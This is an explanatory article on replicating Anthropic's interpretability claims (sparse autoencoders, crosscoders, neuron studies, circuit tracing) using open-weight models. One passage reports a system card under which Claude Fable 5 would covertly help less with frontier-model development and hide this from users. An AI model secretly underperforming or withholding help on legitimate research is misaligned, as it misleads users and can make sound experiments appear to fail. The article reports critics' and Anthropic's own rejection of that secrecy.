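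Computing time depends mostly on how many prompts the replicator thinks are necessary. Each prompt took one machine about 526 seconds. Anthropic used 1,000 prompts for the lenses in its paper, which would take one machine about six days at this rate. According to the released code's documentation, a lens made with about 100 prompts is usable, and that would take about 15 hours. Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, writes that ten seem to work well, which would take about an hour and a half. That estimate appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of invited reviews. It makes sense to start with ten prompts and check whether the readouts change as more are added.

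NLAs need more compute. Training one means running reinforcement learning on two copies of the model, and Anthropic notes that reading a single activation requires generating hundreds of tokens. The company considers it impractical to do this for every token of a long transcript.

Even collecting activations from the largest open-weight models is difficult. To run these models efficiently, programs merge requests into one stream of tokens and split long prompts into pieces, so researchers have to track which activation belongs to which text. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, modified one such program, SGLang, to track this. An error in the tracking could link a feature to the wrong passages and make a real finding look false.

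### Training data and checkpoints

Weights show what a model does now but not how it came to do it. For questions about the effect of training, Michaelov and colleagues recommend models that also come with open data, training code and checkpoints (copies saved during training), such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM. The lenses for Olmo 3 7B cover 24 checkpoints, so a researcher can see when a readout first becomes meaningful. A researcher can also check whether a test prompt appeared in the training data. Comparing several training runs that differ only in their random seed shows which findings are specific to one run. However, fully open models are much smaller than the leading closed ones.

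### Drafts, fellowships and jobs

Seeing a draft before publication gives outsiders some influence over experiments on the closed model. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache discussed the Jacobian lens paper with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey over several rounds in May and June 2026, and the paper changed partly in response to their questions. For instance, they asked whether a concept becomes available to the rest of the model abruptly or gradually, and the paper gained an analysis of ambiguous inputs. According to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Anthropic also asked Nanda for a public review. Nanda considered whether a result about capital cities might come from a simple geometrical relation between the directions for France and Paris, and Anthropic's researchers supplied follow-up experiments on this point.

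Studying an open-weight model could not have answered these questions about Claude. But Anthropic still ran the experiments and decided what to show the reviewers. Nanda used Qwen 3.6 27B, not Claude, to test the findings independently.

A fellowship lets a researcher work with a laboratory's staff, but doesn't necessarily give access to its closed models. The fellows who wrote circuit-tracer had mentors at Anthropic, but the tool they published works on open-weight models. Employees can get more access. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, Anthropic's researchers used NLAs to help find the training data responsible. This required the model's activations, an NLA trained on them, and the training data. An employee with such access could rerun most of the company's published experiments on the original model, though readers may not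 consider the result independent.

### Terms of use and limits on research help

Replicators also use closed models to write code, label features and grade answers, so a company's rules can affect work on open weights too. The forum discussion *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes the clause in Anthropic's terms that forbids using its services to develop competing products, including to develop or train machine-learning models. One participant joked about keeping Claude Code's help with fine-tuning Llama 70B secret from Anthropic. Although an SAE hardly competes with a chatbot, a broad reading of the clause might cover training one.

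Open-weight models also have licence terms, which can extend to tools made from them. *jspace lenses*, a collection for five models, distributes its Gemma lenses under Google's Gemma terms because they derive from Gemma's weights. Its Qwen lens derives from a model with the more permissive Apache licence. The collection also records which revision of each model it used, which is good practice because an owner can update or withdraw even an open-weight model. For the same reason, it is safest to keep a copy of the model.

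Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, came with a more unusual restriction. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison) quotes the original system card, which said that the model would be less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, and that users would not be able to see this. Its examples were pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the company anti-science. Other critics worried about the effect on academic research, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Replicators had a particular reason to worry, because if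 a model covertly writes worse code, their experiment may fail and the failure may look like evidence against the original claim.

Anthropic abandoned the secrecy almost at once. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner. Anthropic called choosing the hidden safeguard the wrong tradeoff and apologised.

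The restriction itself stayed in place. Anthropic states in the system card, as revised on June 11, that its apps send flagged requests to an Opus model and tell the user. Programs that call the model directly get a refusal with a reason, unless the developer has opted into automatic fallback. Anyone who used Fable 5 to grade answers with that option on would have had to log which model responded, because some grades could have come from Opus 4.8. Anthropic maintains that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research, although it warned of more false positives after the change. Fitting a lens to a small model is far from the examples it gives, but collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model on many machines is closer.

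### Why the models stay closed

The best argument for keeping weights closed is the risk of misuse. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable has additional classifiers that block dangerous work in cybersecurity and biology. Anyone who had the weights could run the model without those classifiers. Anthropic believes that the unprotected model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and that a determined state would have a significant chance of gaining access to its biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. If the weights were published, a state wouldn't need to steal them.

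This argument does not justify everything that companies withhold. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that providers let users choose an exact model version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, offer the language model without the surrounding product, and return the probabilities of chosen tokens. A company could do all of this without releasing weights. But more detailed outputs would probably make a model easier to copy, and none of these measures would give outsiders the activations they need to test a claim about mechanisms.

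Competition is the other main reason. Michaelov and colleagues say it is partly why information about commercial models is growing scarcer. Anthropic describes its training data only as a proprietary mix of public, private and synthetic sources. The company also argues against helping competitors on safety grounds, because they might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it says it is uncertain how severe this risk is.

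Critics of the Fable policy replied that such restrictions concentrate power. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, argued that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress. These objections were to limits on use, but they apply at least as much to closed weights, which prevent outsiders from checking what a company says about its own model.

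Commercial secrecy is hardest to defend for old models. A company loses little revenue by releasing a model it no longer sells, and outsiders could then test published findings on the model originally studied. The company might still hesitate if the model has dangerous capabilities or if its release would reveal design choices shared by its successors.

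## Testing the features found by sparse autoencoders

Anthropic's best-known findings about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) come from an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and outside researchers have had to test them on open-weight models. Some repeated the experiments. Others examined the measures used to judge SAEs, or questioned the premise for using them, that single neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be studied individually.

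### What Anthropic claimed

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) applied an SAE to a single-layer transformer and claimed that it found interpretable features that weren't visible in individual neurons, and that changing these features steered the transformer's output. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues repeated both claims for Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. To steer the model, they held a feature at a multiple of its highest observed value. When they held the "transit infrastructure" feature at five times its maximum, Sonnet advised walking across the bridge to get to a nearby grocery store, instead of just walking there.

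Their SAEs computed the activation of feature $i$ as $f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + c_i)$, where training sets the numbers in $w_i$ and $c_i$. Training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert\right]$$

The first term penalises the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction, and the second penalises the total feature activity. A higher $\lambda$ penalises that activity more heavily, which gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over a large sample of activations. The second term includes $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the length of the feature's direction, because otherwise the SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every $f_i$ and doubling every $d_i$.

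This objective does not refer to human concepts or to what the model later does with the activation, so an SAE could do well on it and still contain features that nobody can interpret, or that have no effect when someone changes them. Templeton and colleagues used the loss as a proxy for quality and acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to tell whether the features captured the model's computations.

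### A replication on Llama 3.1 8B

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (January 2026), Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tested both claims. They used Llama Scope, a public set of 32 SAEs with 32,768 features each, one SAE for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. OpenAI's o4-mini supplied the feature labels.

They wanted a feature as concrete as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and chose one from layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It responded to coffee words in English, German and Japanese text, but not to "portafilter" or "crema". They then wrote sentences for each level of Anthropic's 0-to-3 scale, from vacuum energy at 0 to a cappuccino in a busy coffeehouse at 3. Both the average and the maximum activation rose with each level.

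Steering with the features also worked. Llama normally completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but steering a coffee feature with a coefficient of 2 changed the answer to coffee. At −2, Llama completed a prompt about a part of the Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil with something "100% natural" instead of coffee. Features for regret, lists and hypothetical phrases such as "would have" also behaved as their labels suggested.

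Some features did not match their labels. One in layer 29, labeled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature for Morocco also responded to "morsel" and "morals", and one for exposure to hazards responded to a photographer's exposure settings. A feature labeled as being about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

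Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between features. Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee, including one for café culture and one for drinks such as wine and coffee. For each, Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases that fitted its label particularly well. Only two of the five features responded to their own list more strongly than the other four did. The feature for drinks did not respond to the word "coffee" on its own but responded to "cup of poison".

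The effect of steering depended on its strength and the layer. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for coffee and health produced coffee at 5 but hot tea at 6, and the grammar began to get worse at 8. Steering with a feature for pigeons made the model name the American robin at every strength tested. Steering tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and had little effect in late layers.

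These results are good evidence that the basic effects exist outside Claude. They are weaker evidence about how often the effects fail, because Ronge and colleagues looked at selected examples and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They also generated text with some randomness and a fixed seed, so each result they print is a single random draw. If steering slightly lowered the probability of "baseball", that alone could have changed the output to "soccer", even if the feature had nothing to do with soccer. Repeating each prompt with many seeds, and with random directions of the same length, would show whether the feature itself caused the change.

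Anthropic could reply that some of these failures fall outside its claims. Templeton and colleagues studied the middle layer because they expected abstract features there. The coffin example comes from layer 29 of 32, where the model is close to producing its next token, but the features for Morocco and for exposure come from layer 18. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had 1,024 times as many features as each Llama SAE. In their experiments, one "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest, so we should expect some mixing in a small dictionary. Someone who wants to steer a model still needs to know which features to trust.

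Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic chose their four main examples because they were straightforward to interpret, and said that these examples were not representative. In later work on steering, Durmus and colleagues, also at Anthropic, described automatic feature labels as hypotheses. They tested 29 features and found that steering with coefficients between −5 and 5 did little harm to the model's score on a general knowledge test. Ronge and colleagues object that a feature with no effect would easily pass this test.

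Steering fails partly because a feature's label describes the text that activates it, while the effect of steering depends on how the rest of the model uses the feature. Templeton and colleagues had already noticed that a feature's activation poorly predicted the effect of removing it. In *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner of Anthropic report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will work. Replicators who choose features by label alone will probably see more steering failures than necessary.

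### Random networks and random dictionaries

Nobody can inspect millions of features by hand, so researchers rely on automated scores. One language model describes a feature from examples, and another uses the description to predict where the feature is active. If SAEs find what a network has learned, these scores should be much lower for features from an untrained network.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models, on the same models before any training, and on copies with freshly randomised parameters. They also ran a control in which every occurrence of a word got a new random vector, so that the network could not recognise repeated words. For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and had a version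 of Llama 3.1 70B write the descriptions and make the predictions.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models. This fits Anthropic's 2023 result that the scores differed between a trained one-layer transformer and a random one, but that result evidently does not carry over to larger models.

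A random network can score well because it still gives each word its own characteristic activations, which an SAE can pick out. A feature that is active only on "coffee" is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how far each feature was tied to particular words with the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds only to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, and it was generally lower in the random ones. So training did make a difference to the features, but the usual score missed it. Heap and colleagues recommend using the score only alongside random baselines and some measure of abstractness.

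The other way to run a random control is to keep the trained model and randomise the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues did this in several ways on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. One version fixed the features' directions at random values, and another did the same with the weights that determine when each feature is active. A third, which received the interpretability score of 0.87 mentioned earlier, let the directions change during training as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

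The nearly random SAE also did well on other measures. The causal editing test involves changing features so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. The nearly random SAE scored 0.73 on this test and the fully trained one 0.72. When the task was to recognise a topic or a profession from a single feature, the nearly random SAE scored 0.69 and the fully trained one 0.72.

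However, an SAE with this much freedom is not very random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its start $r$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. With thousands of dimensions, a random start is almost at right angles to any particular concept, so training can still bring $d$ to a similarity of about 0.6 with that concept. The versions with fully frozen parts did clearly worse. Frozen directions explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE, and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on causal editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. So the experiments do not show that training an SAE achieves nothing. Korznikov and colleagues themselves describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and not a verdict against SAEs.

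The tests on artificial data also offer some support to defenders of SAEs. Most SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the known features, but TopK, a design that allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once, recovered 43%. It recovered 99.9% in an easier test where every feature was equally common.

### How noisy the benchmarks are

Many comparisons between SAEs rely on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran its tests five times on one unchanged SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Any variation between runs must then come from the test itself. If the standard deviation of the five scores is $s$, two single scores have to differ by about

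$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. For automated interpretability, this threshold was 0.016. For one version of targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether removing a few features damages the recognition of one category but not others, the average score was 0.094 and the threshold 0.083. A single run of that test says almost nothing.

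By these thresholds, which Chanin measured on a different SAE, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 in Korznikov and colleagues' interpretability scores is probably real. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 in recognising concepts from one feature could be noise, because it is smaller than that test's threshold of 0.035.

Targeted probe perturbation and a related test, spurious correlation removal, had a worse problem than noise. Both gave lower scores the longer an SAE trained, at least when they removed 500 features. Taken literally, this means that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin recommends dropping both tests. When he trained four slightly different versions of one design, with three random seeds each, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions. The best of the tests that measure more than reconstruction was a newer one that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

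Reconstruction scores can also make SAEs look better than they are. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually makes the model only about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Researchers often compare this damage with the effect of setting the activations to zero, which harms the model so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Leo Gao, who has trained SAEs on GPT-4, basically agreed but said that reconstruction was not the only thing that mattered. Nanda also thought the point was true, but noted that the damage is hard to convert into computing power and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

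### Whether two training runs find the same features

If a feature is a real part of the model, a second SAE should find it too. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds learn substantially different features, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026).

Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and paired each feature with one from an SAE trained on 500 million. Each feature has one set of numbers that determines when it is active and another that gives its direction, and they matched these separately. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same feature, with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

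| Activations used in training | Shared features, BatchTopK SAE | Shared features, ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

In Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs trained on 50 million activations reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, yet more than half of their features had no close match. Some of the looser matches made little sense. One paired a feature for medical words with a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

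Fully independent runs might agree even less. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the features have the same index number in both SAEs. Each SAE has thousands of features, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. It suggests that the runs started from the same random values.

This instability may be less serious than it sounds. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the features that change between seeds contribute little to the reconstruction and lie in small regions of activation space that do recur. Two SAEs may find the same region and divide it up differently. Failing to find a particular feature in a second SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept. The number of features for a concept, or the exact boundary between two of them, may also depend on the particular SAE rather than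 on the model. Anyone who makes a claim about an individual feature should check whether that feature reappears in a second run.

### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

An ordinary SAE covers one layer of one model. In 2024, Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained on several layers, or on two models, at once. Researchers can use it to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Each feature then has one vector in each model, and if its vector in the original model has almost no length, fine-tuning seems to have added the feature.

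Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, repeated this comparison on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Like Anthropic, they found features shared by both models, features exclusive to the base model, and features exclusive to the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, then examined the features that seemed exclusive to the chat model. Some of them represented concepts that were present in both models. The sparsity penalty had favored shrinking one of the two directions to zero, or representing the same concept with a separate feature for each model. Using a different sparsity rule greatly reduced this problem and revealed more features that really were specific to the chat model.

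The replication therefore supported the general method but not a basic part of its interpretation. Anyone who uses a crosscoder to look for something that training introduced, such as a hidden behaviour, should check separately that the feature is missing from the original model.

### Whether sparse features help with practical tasks

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training examples. Simple classifiers that read the model's raw activations did better than classifiers limited to a few SAE features, especially on the unfamiliar prompts. Training SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team then deprioritized fundamental research on SAEs. As Korznikov and colleagues note, Wu and colleagues also found in 2025 that SAEs did worse than other methods on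 practical tasks.

This matters because a company that wants to monitor its model will use whatever catches the most harmful prompts. The comparison is not entirely fair to SAEs, though, because the simple classifier needs labelled examples of harmful prompts, whereas an SAE can find a concept that nobody had thought to look for. DeepMind's team still found SAEs helpful for noticing spurious patterns in its datasets. Anthropic also still works on them, and *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 describes a new kind of SAE that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

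### Whether single neurons mix unrelated concepts

Anthropic began the 2023 paper with the premise behind SAEs, that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

There are two ways to test the premise, because a neuron both reads from the residual stream and writes to it. An MLP layer with neurons $j$ adds

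$$\sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j$$

to the stream, where $a_j(x)$ is the neuron's activation and $v_j$ is a fixed direction. One can look at all the inputs that make $a_j$ large, or at what $v_j$ does to the model's output. In many recent models $a_j$ can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and researchers often treat the two signs, or poles, separately.

The early evidence was about inputs. In Anthropic's 2023 paper, the median neuron of the one-layer transformer scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The same year, an OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

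Both figures appear in Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which he argues that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence. Cammarata started the OpenAI project and helped find the original examples in InceptionV1. He now works at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the question. In October 2026 he reported preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, in which roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

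Cammarata gives two explanations for the change. For InceptionV1, he attributes the change to the architecture. After modifications that help deep layers learn, with the same data and number of parameters, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. For language models, he thinks that apparently unrelated inputs often have a common history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

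That example also shows how much depends on the definition. A rater in 2023 who saw "iy" and "do it yourself" side by side would probably have called the neuron mixed, while Cammarata counts it as one job with an offshoot. He also gives more weight to strong activations than to weak ones, and says the share changes with the threshold. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% is best treated as a rough estimate.

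The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert activations on every token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used them to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, so a harder test replaced a neuron with a simulation based on its description. For strong activations, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons do mix concepts.

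In an outside test soon afterward, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) pointed out that the sparsity figures came from a single model and repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, with 21.5% in the largest Gemma 3 and 37.9% in the smallest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many per token. Even 21.5% is well above the 7.8% in the Goodfire paper. The sparsity that Tigges and colleagues found is therefore not typical of every model, and someone who wants to explain a prediction from a large model may still have to read a great many neurons. The test did not examine whether each of those neurons has one job, which is Cammarata's main claim.

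*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, also examined neurons, focusing on their outputs. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to translate each neuron's output direction into words, then tested these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their output to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

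One of their examples shows how both sides can be right. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron clearly mixes unrelated things. But in both cases it promotes the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. The automatic description of the neuron, which was based on when it activates, did not mention John.

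| Model | Question about its neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer (2023) | Can a rater explain what activates the neuron? | Median score of 0 out of 14 |
| GPT-2 XL (2023) | Does an automatic description predict its activations? | Yes for about 1.7%, by the most generous measure |
| Qwen3-32B (2026) | Does each pole have one main job? | Yes for roughly 90% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (2026) | Can a judge tell activating passages from random text? | 95% accuracy |
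| Open-weight models including Llama 3.1 8B (2026) | Does it add two unrelated concepts at once? | In about 1% of sampled cases or fewer |

No two rows test the same question on the same model, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure progress or show that the earlier result was a mistake. Separating the effect of newer models from that of better tools would require applying the 2026 methods to the 2023 models, or the old rating scale to Qwen. Cammarata did go back to InceptionV1, which makes his case stronger for image models than for language models.

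Neurons have proved worth studying directly, although researchers had concluded otherwise after correctly observing that a neuron can be active on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers given labelled examples. DeepMind found the same weakness in SAEs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used them to trace circuits.

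This removes one argument for preferring SAE features to neurons, but it doesn't make the features false. It also gives replicators a useful alternative in neurons, which are part of the model. Two researchers with the same weights will always have the same neurons, but their SAEs may find different features.

### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs find features that people can interpret | Reproduced | Several features of Llama 3.1 8B matched their labels, one of them in three languages |
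| The features steer a model in line with their labels | Reproduced in part | Selected features worked, but others had unexpected effects or worked only at certain strengths |
| Interpretability scores separate trained from random transformers | Reproduced in part | The scores differed in small Pythia models but overlapped in the largest |
| Crosscoders show which features fine-tuning added | Reproduced in part | The groups of features appeared again in Gemma 2 2B, but some "exclusive" concepts were in both versions |
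| SAEs do worse than simpler methods on practical tasks | Reproduced | DeepMind's team and Wu and colleagues both found this, on different tasks |
| Many neurons respond to unrelated inputs | Reproduced in part | Newer studies found such neurons again, but most strong activations in the Qwen models had one main job |
| Neurons are therefore a poor unit of study | Contradicted as a general rule | In several open-weight models, researchers could describe neurons and steer with them |
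| Claude 3 Sonnet has the particular features that Anthropic described | Untested | Outsiders have neither the model nor the SAEs |

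## Testing traced circuits and the claim that Claude plans its rhymes

A list of features, whether they are SAE features or neurons, does not show how one leads to another. Anthropic developed circuit tracing, the method behind the Dallas result, to show those connections. Researchers outside Anthropic have since found the Dallas circuit in open-weight models without much difficulty. A second finding from the same paper, that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks the rhyme for a line of poetry before writing the line, has been much harder to reproduce.

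### Building and testing an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method in full. It starts with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which has a set of features for each layer of the model. The features at layer $\ell$ read the residual stream $x^\ell$ there:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

JumpReLU lets a number through if it is above a threshold and otherwise returns zero, so most features are inactive on any given token. The CLT's prediction of what the MLP at layer $\ell$ will add is a sum over all the features up to that layer:

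$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimizes the squared error between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and the MLP's true output, plus a penalty on feature activity. Unlike an SAE, which only reconstructs an activation, a CLT approximates the step from an MLP's input to its output, so researchers can use it to follow a computation from one layer to the next.

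Replacing the MLPs with the CLT produces only a rough copy of the original model. On an 18-layer test model, the replacement with the best CLT gave the same top token as the original on half of the prompts in a set that excluded the easiest predictions. Adding the error terms, and copying the attention patterns and scaling factors from the original run, makes the replacement model match the original exactly on the prompt under study. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the CLT has found the right mechanism.

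With the attention patterns and scaling factors fixed, features affect each other linearly. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct paths between the two. The total input to the target is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" has a threshold of 4, and it receives 3 from the "Texas" features and 2 from the features for saying a capital. Its input is 5, so it is active. Without the "Texas" features, its input would be 2, and it would switch off. The graph therefore gives a prediction that the researchers can test on the original model.

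Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The default pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour, but still leaves hundreds of nodes for a person to label and group. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. Ameisen and colleagues report that the effects of interventions generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations.

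The method fixes the attention patterns, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. When a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word works mainly by changing where the model attends. This limitation matters for poetry because a model might find its rhyme by attending to the previous line.

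### Rebuilding circuits on open-weight models

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the findings about Haiku on Gemma 2 2B in *circuit-tracer*, the paper accompanying the library of the same name. Two of the four authors had also worked on the original. Using a CLT with 2.5 million features, they found "Texas" features in the graph for the Dallas prompt and "California" features in the graph for Oakland. They then multiplied the "Texas" activations by −4 and set the "California" features to 10 times their original values, holding the changes through layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin", originally the top answer, fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%. The chart with these figures shows a reworded prompt, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", so anyone who repeats the test should try both wordings.

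The other finding was that Haiku represents the language of its answer separately from the content. Lindsey and colleagues had asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and changed the language of the answer by swapping one set of features for another. Hanna and colleagues ran a simpler test on Gemma. They gave it a Spanish sentence about the sport that Michael Jordan plays, and it continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the "Spanish" features to −2 times their normal values, it continued in English, about the Boston Celtics. They suppressed Spanish but did not replace it with a language they had chosen, and they print only one continuation for each condition. In neither case study did they compare the result with the effect of changing random features. The state swap is still fairly convincing, because an arbitrary change would be unlikely to produce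 the capital of California.

Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas case study without a transcoder. They traced the task through the ordinary MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, found small groups of neurons for steps such as mapping a city to its state, and changed the answer by steering those groups. Their result therefore can't be an artifact of a transcoder adding a "Texas" step that the model doesn't have. The agreement between Gemma, Llama and Haiku is good evidence that language models commonly take the intermediate step.

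Nobody had an independent account of the circuits in these models to compare with the graphs. There is one for GPT-2 Small, which can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a plausible later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that certain neurons suppress years before the start year and promote years after it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports whether a CLT finds the same mechanism. The company trained a CLT with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 Small, made a graph for the 1711 prompt, and varied the start year to see how the most influential features responded.

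Many of the features promoted later years, but they depended less on the start year than the known neurons do. The most influential feature for the answer "18" favours years above about 60 whatever the start year is, so it promotes 1762 even for a war that began in 1790. At the other extreme, one feature has an effect only for start years from 6 to 14, where it promotes years from 10 to about 30. The researchers were surprised to find that the CLT also had features for whether a number is odd or even.

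Part of the difference probably arises because Goodfire selected features on a single prompt, whereas the 2023 study combined statistics from many. Goodfire suspects that other narrow features cover the remaining ranges of years. If so, the CLT has split one comparison across many features, and the graph for 1711 contains only a few of them. Someone with only that graph might conclude that GPT-2 favors late years and miss that it compares two numbers. A replicator who traces a circuit on one prompt should therefore at least check how the circuit's features behave on others.

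### The original claim about rhymes

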